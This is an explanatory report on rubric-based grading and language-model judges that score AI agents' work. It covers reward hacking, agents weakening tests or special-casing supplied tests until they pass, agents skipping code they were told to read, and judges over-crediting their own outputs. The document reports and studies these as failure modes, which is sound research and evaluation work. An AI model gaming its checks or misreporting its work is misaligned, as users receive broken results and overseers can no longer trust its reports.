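# Blind spots of self-written rubrics and language-model judges used as agent targets

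## How does a rubric or a model's verdict become an agent's target?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A typical example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the software calls the model, carries out the actions named in its output (such as reading a file, editing it or running a tool), and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels it. This process requires some way to judge when the task is complete and whether the result is good.

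Some work can be graded with an exact test. A program passes its test suite or fails, and a sum has one right answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such work with open-ended questions in medicine and science, where a good answer has to be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned. No answer key covers all of these qualities. Tests can be awkward even for code, because running them may require a separately prepared environment for each problem, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) points out.

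When no test exists, developers describe a good result in writing and have a language model compare the actual result with that description. The description is called a rubric, and it lists criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric consists of small statements that are each true or false of the output. Most of the rubrics discussed below are atomic.

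A judge is a language model that scores an output or decides whether it meets a criterion. Some papers call it a verifier or a grader. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that pairing a judge with a rubric is appealing because a list of failed criteria gives reasons for a low score, which a single number does not, and because developers can add criteria or change their weights when they want different behaviour.

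### From criteria to a score

To act on a list of yes-or-no verdicts, a program usually has to turn them into one number. Mahmoud and colleagues give a general form. Each criterion has a weight. Positive weights mark things the answer should do, negative weights mark things it should avoid, and the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{positive weights met}+\text{absolute negative weights avoided}}{\text{sum of all absolute weights}}$$

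which always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks why a web server went down overnight, and the rubric has four criteria: the answer states the cause (weight 3), gives sources (2), uses headings (1), and contains a false statement (−2). The absolute weights add up to 8. An agent's answer has sources, headings and a false statement, but doesn't state the cause. It should score 3/8. The table shows how the same answer scores when the judge makes a mistake.

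| Criterion | Weight | Accurate judge | Judge misses the false statement | Judge also credits a vague hint at the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the cause | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives sources | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses headings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a false statement | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two wrong verdicts out of four raise a poor answer to full marks. It then ranks above a plain answer that states the cause, cites the logs and contains nothing false, but gets 7/8 from an accurate judge because it has no headings.

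Many systems use a simpler formula without negative weights, dividing the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight. Raghavendra and colleagues use this formula, as does *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of training against rubrics. Under it, the server answer scores 3/6 with or without the false statement, because none of the remaining criteria concern false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights, but every weight in their training datasets was positive.

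### Three uses of the verdict

A rubric score or a model's verdict becomes an agent's target when developers use it to reward the agent in training, choose among finished attempts, or decide when to end a work loop.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Researchers call the model in training the policy, since they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common choice of algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, and GRPO compares every answer with its siblings. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) gives the comparison as

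$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. Since the group average serves as the yardstick, GRPO needs no second network to predict how well an answer ought to do.

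For example, four answers to the server question might all have the faults described above and deserve 3/8. If the judge catches the false statement in only two of them, the scores are 3/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 5/8. The mean is 4/8, the standard deviation is 1/8, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update then favours whatever distinguished the false statements that the judge missed, even though no answer was better than another. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to learning.

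The same arithmetic applies to agents. *SmartSnap* (2025) uses GRPO on whole trajectories (complete records of an agent's run), so one score makes the entire sequence of actions more or less likely. Frontier developers also train against rubrics. For tasks without a simple check, the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rubric-guided training data and the use of the policy itself as the judge, so one network learns both to produce answers and to grade them. The developers credit this combination with robust scoring, but a misconception in the network can affect both the answer and the grade.

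Choosing among finished attempts involves no training. Raghavendra and colleagues had a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, attempt each of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified 16 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored each code repository beforehand and wrote a rubric for the repair. GPT-5 then graded all 16 attempts against that rubric, and the highest-scoring one was selected. The selected repairs passed the benchmark's tests, which were hidden from both the rubric writer and the judge, on 54.2% of the problems. Random choice would have achieved 39.6%, and a perfect chooser with access to the hidden tests 65.6%. Selection by rubric therefore gained 14.6 of the 26 percentage points possible over random choice. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers selection by a judge as a feature. When a user runs several agents in parallel, the software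 evaluates all the solutions, recommends one and comments on why.

In a work loop, the judge's verdict decides whether the agent stops. Wrongly rejecting a good draft adds one more round of work, but wrongly accepting a bad one (a false positive) ends the loop with the bad draft as the result. More rounds also mean more chances for a false positive. If a draft stays bad and the judge has an independent 10% chance of passing it at each check, the chance that it gets through is 10% after one check, 27% after three and 88% after twenty. In real loops, the chance can be lower because a judge tends to repeat its verdict on similar drafts, or higher because the agent sees the judge's objections and may answer them without fixing the draft.

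### One loop, step by step

Anthropic sells such a loop as Outcomes, a beta feature of its hosted agent service. According to the current documentation, *Define outcomes*, the developer supplies a description of the deliverable and a required rubric. Anthropic recommends explicit criteria, such as a price column that contains numbers, because vague ones lead to noisy grading. The agent starts work immediately and saves its files. The platform then starts a grader, which this report calls a judge, in a separate context window. A context window is the text a model can process at one time, so the judge does not have access to the agent's reasoning.

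The judge scores each criterion independently and explains which ones passed and which failed. If all pass, the result is "satisfied" and the session goes idle. If any fail, the result is "needs revision", the explanation goes to the agent, and a new round begins. The developer can cap the number of rounds, with a default of 3 and a maximum of 20. At the cap, the session ends after a closing turn, with no further evaluation. The loop also stops if the rubric does not fit the deliverable or someone interrupts it.

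*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example in Anthropic's developer cookbook, shows a complete run. The task was to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics. The rubric was much more specific than the task. For example, the task listed "named-operator economics", while the rubric required the net income or loss from a charging company's most recent annual or quarterly report (10-K or 10-Q), cited directly to the filing at the US securities regulator. The judge also had to open every cited page and search it for the quoted words.

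The first draft failed on two topics because it described the electricity charges for peak demand without a figure and cited a news article for the operator EVgo's financial loss. The second draft included the figure, but the judge rejected it because its source for EVgo's loss was an earnings press release filed with the regulator. The third draft passed, just under 13 minutes after the start. The two rejections show the design at its best, because the judge opened the sources and identified a distinction that a hurried human reviewer could easily miss.

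The final verdict looks less sound. According to the log, the run took place on 6 May 2026, but the approved brief gives EVgo's loss for fiscal 2024. By May, a listed American company with a calendar financial year would ordinarily have published its 2025 annual report. The figure therefore probably fails the "most recent" requirement in the same criterion over which the judge had twice sent the brief back. The judge did not mention the date in its explanation.

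Nowicki and Bhat warn that the default failure is a grader that approves everything, and they advise rubric writers to demand concrete evidence before a pass. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the feature, reports that agents using the loop succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop. The improvement reached 10 points at most and was greatest on the most difficult tasks. The figures are internal, and the announcement does not explain how the testers measured success. If they used a similar judge, its errors would be counted as gains.

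### Who writes the criteria, and who applies them

Other companies have built similar loops. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a component called RubricMiddleware. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes a judge that reviews the transcript of the agent's work and sends back feedback on each failed criterion, again for up to three rounds by default. The judge can run tests or read files if the developer gives it the tools. Otherwise it relies on the transcript alone. *Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026) compares the component to the /goal command in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

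The two commands share a name but differ in who decides whether the goal is met. In Claude Code, the user types a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and judges whether the condition holds, does not hold yet, or can never hold. This judge runs no commands and opens no files, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. Codex's documented design has no second model. The working model itself marks the goal complete after an audit, in which it must compare the objective with concrete evidence such as test results and changed files, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*.

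| System | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | What the judge can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Nowicki and Bhat) | The developer, or Claude working from a good example | The same model as the agent, in a fresh context | The finished files, with the agent's own tools |
| RubricMiddleware (LangChain) | The developer | A separate model, often smaller | The transcript, plus any tools the developer adds |
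| /goal in Claude Code (Anthropic) | The user | A small, fast model | The conversation only |
| /goal in Codex (OpenAI) | The user, or Codex in draft | The working model | Files, tests and logs it has access to |
| Best of 16 (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | The problem, the rubric and the final code change |

An agent can take part in writing the criteria for its work or in applying them. A rubric or set of checks is self-written if the model whose work it will score, or a copy of that model, wrote it. OpenAI invites users to let Codex draft its own goal and advises them to tighten the draft before they activate it. A judge that runs in a separate context, as in Outcomes, doesn't see the agent's justifications for its work, but it has the same knowledge and the same gaps because it is the same model.

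The security firm Trail of Bits uses Codex to find software bugs and has it draft the goal for each run. According to the firm's *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), it then asks Codex how a future model might be lazy in pursuing that goal, and has Codex revise the criteria to prevent this before the run starts.

### Where the target can come loose

The criteria can fail to state what someone wants, the judge can reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from the criteria, and that conclusion can differ from what happens in the world. Fixing one of these mismatches may not fix another.

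The criteria can fail to capture what is wanted. If a rubric for the server question has no criterion about truth, even a flawless judge would have to give full marks to a fluent fabrication. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a rubric-design limitation, and they found it among rubrics that mostly rewarded the presence of content. The judge can also misapply a sound criterion, as seems to have happened with EVgo's figures. They call this verifier failure. To expose it, they give the same answers and rubric to a stronger set of judges. To expose gaps in the criteria, they have strong judges rate the answers without any rubric.

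A judge can read the evidence correctly and still be wrong about the world, because the agent produced the evidence. If an agent in Claude Code weakens the tests until they pass, the condition that the small model checks is still met as written. Anthropic therefore suggests adding constraints, such as that no other test file may change. Trail of Bits noticed that Codex tends to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly told to read all of it, so the firm built aicov, a tool that records which lines Codex has read. An outcome measure extends that idea to the result, measuring it in the world independently of what the agent says about its work.

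Such breaks do more harm when the score is a target, because they no longer occur at random. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now familiar in a shorter form, "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Here the measure is the proxy score, which is optimised in place of the quality that people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while that quality stays the same or gets worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a narrower definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, which covers only cases where the true objective falls. Reward hacking doesn't require intent. The four-answer example above is a small case of it, and involves only an average and a judge with a weakness.

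*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the mechanism into one line:

$$\text{judge's score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length or an answer's claim that it is correct. Training raises the judge's score, and it can do so by raising either quality or bias. In this model, reward hacking is growth in the average bias during training. Better answers may be the easiest way to a higher score early in training, but not later. *RubricArmor* cites a similar result from Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a "gold" model that served as the ground truth.

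Researchers cannot measure an answer's true quality directly, so they detect the divergence with a reference score from a stronger or independent evaluator. They use this score to check the proxy score and never to train on. *Rubric Dropout* evaluates the policy every 20 training steps, when both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each response. A widening gap between the two scores is a sign of divergence. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, and if both judges overlook the same false statement, the gap stays at zero.

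## What does an agent miss when it writes its own checks?

When an agent writes both a program and its tests, we should expect the tests to miss some of the program's mistakes, because both come from a single reading of the task. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) express this argument in symbols, with $R$ for what people want, $S$ for the written specification and $P$ for the program. The agent derives both $P$ and a test suite, $T_b$, from its own interpretation of the specification, $\hat{S}$. Each test pairs an input with an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output is right. The agent revises its work until $P$ passes $T_b$ and any tests the user supplied.

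If the agent's interpretation $\hat{S}$ differs from the specification $S$, the program $P$ and the tests can contain the same error, so $P$ passes while violating $S$. A clean test run then shows only that $P$ matches $\hat{S}$ on the inputs the agent tried, and more tests based on $\hat{S}$ won't reveal the misreading. This can happen even when the agent is thorough and under no pressure to score well.

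Suppose the specification for a library's loan renewal function reads "a renewal adds 14 days to the due date", and the agent takes this to mean 14 days after the day of renewal. If a book due on 20 May is renewed on 15 May, the new due date should be 3 June, but the agent's program returns 29 May. The agent tests an early renewal, but it works out the expected date from its own reading, so it also gets 29 May and the test passes. Its tests for leap years and month ends pass too. A self-written rubric would miss the error too. If the criterion reads "the new due date is 14 days after the renewal", even a flawless judge has to mark it as met.

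The tests can also cover too little, even when the agent interprets the rule correctly. Suppose it writes a correct program but only tests renewals made on the due date, when both readings give the same answer. If someone later changes the program to count from the day of renewal, every test will still pass. Sion and April call this incomplete self-evidence.

### Misread tasks and thin tests

Sion and April's own experiment found gaps in the agent's tests but no misreadings of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services five times each, working from ten written requirements per service. All 15 final programs passed hidden tests, so there were no misreadings to find. The researchers also ran the agent's tests on 46 copies of the reference programs, each with one deliberate fault. The tests caught 85.1% of the faults. The same model in a fresh context, writing tests first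 from the specification and then with the code in view, caught 95.4%.

The faults that accounted for the difference were similar. One service gave each payment a key so that a retry could not charge the customer twice, and the key had to belong to the user. A faulty copy tied the key to the login session instead. The agent had correctly tied it to the user every time but had never tested this. Its suites missed this fault and a similar one in all five runs, while tests from the fresh context caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

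The researchers also deliberately left five points open in one specification. The agent with a fresh context, which read the specification before seeing any code, raised two of them in most runs, while the original agent never raised either. This matters for the misreading argument because an agent that silently settles an open point has no reason to test the alternative.

It is less clear that a different model would do better than a fresh copy of the same one. Tests by GPT-5.5, from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the agent's own tests did. The study used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability. Separate authors can also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program independently and found that the versions tended to fail on the same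 inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that groups of versions written separately by agents also failed on exactly the same inputs, even across different agents and programming languages.

Other experiments used tasks that agents do fail. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests, runs its code against them and revises. In most of its failures, the final code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's held-out ones. The code and tests may have shared a misreading of the task, or the tests may have checked too little. Revision can also introduce errors, because when code and test disagree, the agent has to guess which is wrong and may break correct code to satisfy a mistaken test.

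*TestSuiteBench* (2026) helps separate the two explanations. Its developers repeatedly had agents write programs and tests from a draft specification, traced the failures, and corrected the specification wherever it was unclear or contradictory. The programs improved, and more of the tests were valid. But the tests' mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs they catch, stayed low. A clearer specification seems to reduce misreadings without making an agent test more thoroughly.

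Many of the requirements that agents miss are stated explicitly. *FeatureArc* (2026) has coding agents extend a program in stages. In a sample of 60 failed stages, the first unmet expectation was explicit in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. In a comparison of runs of the same stage, the pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's last self-written tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed. Even when the agent's tests addressed every criterion, the hidden pass rate was only 50.4%. A test that already passes on the old code can't show that the new work succeeded, but agents first ran their new test on the old code to confirm that it failed in only 23 of 321 cases.

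### Ten agents check their first attempts

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's own checks give the right answer. Terminal agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a command line. The researchers ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark with an official evaluator for every task. The basic instructions didn't tell the agents to check their work.

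A final score can't show whether the checks helped, since an agent may have fixed an early error or never made one. The researchers therefore looked for the first complete candidate in each run, which is the earliest version of the work the agent could have handed in. Three language models read each transcript without seeing the official result, marked where this candidate appeared, and noted whether the agent's next round of checks exposed an error. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task environment and ran the official evaluator on the result. The evaluator returned a valid result in 2,498 of 2,549 replays.

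The agents checked their candidates in 99.53% of cases. The checks exposed an error in only 61.43% of the wrong candidates, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors exposed. Of the correct candidates, 90.25% passed without an error signal, but so many wrong ones also passed that only 51.52% of all passing candidates were correct.

For example, suppose 31 of 100 first candidates are right, which is close to the study's average of 31.93%. About 28 of the 31 right ones pass (90.25%), and so do about 27 of the 69 wrong ones (38.57%).

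| | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check finds no error | 28 | 27 | 55 |
| Check finds an error | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

A candidate that passes the check is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. The check accepts most right candidates and catches most wrong ones, but there were more wrong candidates to begin with. The table is illustrative, because the published rates are averages across ten models and such averages don't combine exactly. If the agents repaired half of the 42 exposed errors, 52 tasks would end correctly, but the study's average final accuracy was 57.34%. Later rounds of checking, which the 61.43% figure excludes, probably explain part of the difference.

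Stronger models' first checks tended to expose a smaller share of their own wrong candidates. GPT-5.5 ended with 78.65% of tasks correct, but its first checks exposed only 49.60% of its wrong candidates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, ended with 38.20% correct, and its first checks exposed 71.53%. This is probably because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to find. A pass was still more reliable from a strong model, because more of its candidates were right to begin with. Passing candidates were correct 67.32% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.75% for Qwen3.5-9B.

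These numbers depend on labels from three models, which were right between 77% and 87% of the time on 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed. The models were also told to count an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even when the agent at first failed to notice it, so the detection rate may overstate how well the agents detect errors.

### What self-checking still achieves

Self-checking is still useful. When a check signaled an error, the candidate was wrong 92.65% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete candidate and the end of the run, and by at least 14.6 points for every model.

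One of the study's examples shows where self-checking works best. The agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. Its first full attempt was wrong, but it ran a proof checker, which rejected one step, and then corrected that step. The agent chose to run the check, but the checker applied its own fixed rules. In the library example, the agent also supplied the expected date, so nothing outside its own reading could show that the date was wrong.

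Agents can also learn to check better. Luo and colleagues had three small Qwen3.5 models produce first candidates, let a stronger model check and repair them, and then trained the small models on those checks and repairs. The small models then solved 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points more of the benchmark. On average, 7.24 points of the gain came after the first candidate and 5.50 points came from better first candidates.

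### Reviewing code without knowing its author

If an agent's own checks missed errors only because they shared its reading of the request, a reviewer who starts afresh should find those errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 coding requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and builds on the code it left from earlier requests. Hidden tests run after each request, and the agent never learns the results.

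For the review condition, the researchers paired each of 109 faulty implementations from each of ten models with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. They removed everything that identified which model wrote the code, then had all ten models review all 2,180 implementations. Reviewers could write and run tests before they accepted or rejected the code. They were right in 53% of the 21,800 reviews.

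Reviewers failed in opposite ways, as these four examples show. The last column gives the share of matched pairs in which the reviewer rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
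| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Astra looked stricter than Claude Opus 4.8, but it rejected about three in five implementations whether they were faulty or correct. Some reviewers also judged their own code more leniently, even with the author's name removed. The reviewers' tests ran properly in at least 94% of reviews, but even the best reviewer's tests failed the faulty version and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs.

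Reviewers who had no part in writing the code also missed its faults, so a shared reading can't be the whole explanation. The 53% figure applies only to code that had been submitted as finished, usually after its authors had run tests, so most of the easy errors were already gone. Some of the hidden tests were also faulty. A model judge re-ran the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of the failures to tests that were stricter than the specification or in conflict with it. A reviewer who accepts code that fails such a test may well be right. Faulty tests in about one case in six could lower the scores, but they couldn't explain why seven of the ten reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty code.

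In ordinary work on the same benchmark, agents' submissions failed the hidden tests almost as often after passing self-written tests as they did otherwise. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The second figure includes the submissions that followed a passing run, and the published figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for the rest.

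Many of the missed errors lay outside the new feature. In 44% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the agent had done what was asked but broken something that used to work. Across all such breakages, the agent had usually broken behaviour that it had built itself for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see. In one case, GPT-5.6 found the relevant code in the project's history, saw that it was only one commit old, and decided that there was nothing to preserve. Two tests from the earlier request then failed. These categories are rough, because a language model assigned them, and two such models agreed on only 55% of labels in an earlier round.

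Self-written tests can also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran them on the human developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites. In Sion and April's study, which used small services and precise specifications, at most 2.3% of the tests required incorrect behavior. An agent that knows only the request apparently has to guess many details that the surrounding code would settle.

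### Criteria written after reading the code

Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to select the best of 16 software repairs, and had their rubric writer read the code first. Its four groups of criteria covered whether a change stays in the right places, meets the request, avoids cheating such as weakened tests, and should run as intended. A model that sees only the problem description might write a criterion that the repair must target the code for "relational operators". After reading the project, it could instead require a specific new method in a named class, which is much easier to judge.

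Rubrics worked better when the model writing them could read the project's code. With access, they selected successful repairs on 40.6% of problems when the repairs came from Qwen3-32B, and on 54.2% when they came from the stronger coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Without access, these rates were 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points lower. Tests written by the same model, also after exploring the project, selected successful repairs on 33.6% and 49.0% of problems. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that tests are more brittle, because they have to run without errors and also separate good repairs from bad ones.

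The rubric scores agreed fairly well with the hidden tests: a repair that passed the tests would score higher than one that failed about 89% of the time. When a repair passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the repair had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as having little value, for example because they required one particular solution. No human checked these classifications.

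Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics in the main experiment, but the researchers also tried other writers, including Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the model that had produced the repairs being judged. Choosing repairs with its self-written rubrics yielded a successful one on about 45% of problems, compared with 54.2% for Claude's rubrics and 39.6% for random choice. The self-written rubrics therefore improved on random choice by only about a third as much as Claude's did.

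That shortfall may not come from a shared misreading. Rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, which had not written the repairs, did slightly worse, at around 43%. The rubric writer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the repairs, although the two Qwen models are related and may share blind spots. The experiment only tested how well rubrics select among finished repairs. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training against such rubrics to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

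### Honest oversight and gaming

An agent that misreads its task and an agent that exploits its tests can both finish with passing tests and a wrong program. Suppose the library supplies one test, which expects 3 June for the book due on 20 May. An agent that misread the rule fails this test and can then correct its program, but an agent that adds a special case for those dates passes, and its program is still wrong for every other loan.

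Sion and April explain why a loop allows this second behaviour. A loop that ends when the supplied tests pass accepts any program that passes them, and far more programs pass a handful of tests than meet the whole specification. They cite studies in which coding agents altered tests or memorised test inputs. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that if an agent can call its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't establish that it built what the user asked for.

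Oversight and cheating both lower an agent's score on hidden tests, so a low score can't show which happened. The code and the record of the agent's actions are better evidence, since special cases and edited tests leave traces there. Most of the failures described above look like oversight. The agents in the BOBA study never saw the hidden tests or their results, so they couldn't target them. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, repairs that failed the hidden tests often still scored well on the criteria against cheating.

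Hiding the library's test keeps the agent from writing a special case for it. But if the agent misunderstood the renewal rule, hiding the test won't prevent the wrong program, and it removes the one piece of evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

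## Do judges favour their own work?

A judge shows self-preference when it over-credits its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than it over-credits other models' outputs. A high grade for its own answer isn't enough to show this, because that answer may be the best one, or the judge may be lenient with every answer.

To detect whether a judge favours its own model family, researchers need to know which outputs deserved credit as well as how the judge ruled. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents' work, compares how often a judge criticises the steps of agents from its own family and from other families. If a judge criticises agents from its own family less, it may be favouring them, or those agents may have made fewer mistakes.

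Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at criteria that an output fails, and count how often the judge passes them anyway. They then compare the judge's false-positive rates:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{rate on the judge's own failed criteria}}{\text{average rate on unrelated models' failed criteria}}$$

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 20% of those that unrelated models' answers fail. Its ratio is 1.5. If it wrongly passes 30% in both cases, it is lenient, but its ratio is 1. The calculation excludes criteria that an answer meets, so a judge can't raise its ratio by correctly passing its own answers. The comparison also excludes other models from the judge's family, because the judge may favour them too.

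### Twelve models grade one another

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models answer the same prompts and then grade all the answers, including their own, one criterion at a time. The models belonged to five families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The researchers also took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench. They treated each test as a criterion, so the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of opinion such as tone. It has no ground truth for whether a response meets a criterion,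 so the researchers used a majority vote of five large judges, one from each family.

Checkable criteria did not prevent self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.15. The evidence from IFEval was much weaker, because eleven ratios were above 1 but only two were statistically distinguishable from it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on 7 wrong passes among the 32 instructions it had failed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

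On HealthBench, several judges had ratios clearly above 1 and several had ratios clearly below it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while the two Llama judges scored 0.80 and 0.71, which means they were stricter with their own failures than with other models'. The researchers measured the effect on benchmark scores by comparing each judge's scores with the reference and subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave itself almost 11 points too many on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 too many, which could change the order of leading models.

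The reference probably understates the bias, because it includes votes from each judge's own model family. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without the judge's family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

### How to read a ratio of 20

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench is so large mainly because GPT-5 makes very few mistakes on other models' work. The table shows the rates used to calculate the ratios for six judges.

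| Judge | Own failed tests passed | Unrelated models' failed tests passed | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1 |

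Llama 4 Maverick has a wider gap than gpt-oss-120B but a much lower ratio, because it is lenient with every model. A lenient judge can't have a high ratio. Llama 4 Scout passes 67.8% of the tests that unrelated models failed, so its ratio would be only 1.47 even if it passed all of its own failed tests. The same limit applies on IFEval, where Gemma 3 4B passed about 96% of the instructions that unrelated models had failed. Its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04, so a ratio close to 1 is little evidence either way about bias.

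A high ratio can also come with a small effect on the final score. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests and, judging its own work, wrongly passed 128 of those. These wrong passes would raise its measured pass rate by about 2 percentage points, while Llama 4 Scout's 2,300 would raise Scout's by about 40. But GPT-5 still missed more than a third of its own failures, which is a serious weakness in a judge whose approval ends a work loop.

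GPT-5's mistakes could be harder to spot, since strong models tend to fail in less obvious ways. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. Within most groups GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15, although in the easiest group with any failures it passed none of its own failures. When they looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, the ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty therefore seems to explain part of the original ratio of 20, but not all of it.

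These figures are less precise than their confidence intervals suggest, because the researchers calculated the intervals as if the tests were independent. In fact, one misread program can produce wrong verdicts on many tests at once.

### What changes the bias

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it checked criteria one by one. Self-preference was about the same when the judge gave an overall score as when it checked criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to pick out its own answer.

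Some criteria are also more vulnerable to self-preference than others. With a negative criterion, such as "contains a false statement", over-crediting an answer means overlooking a fault. On HealthBench, a judge's extra odds of over-crediting its own answer were only about 8% higher for negative criteria. The topic seemed to matter more. The extra odds roughly doubled for criteria about emergency referrals and rose more than sixfold for those about communication, though the true factor for communication could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38.

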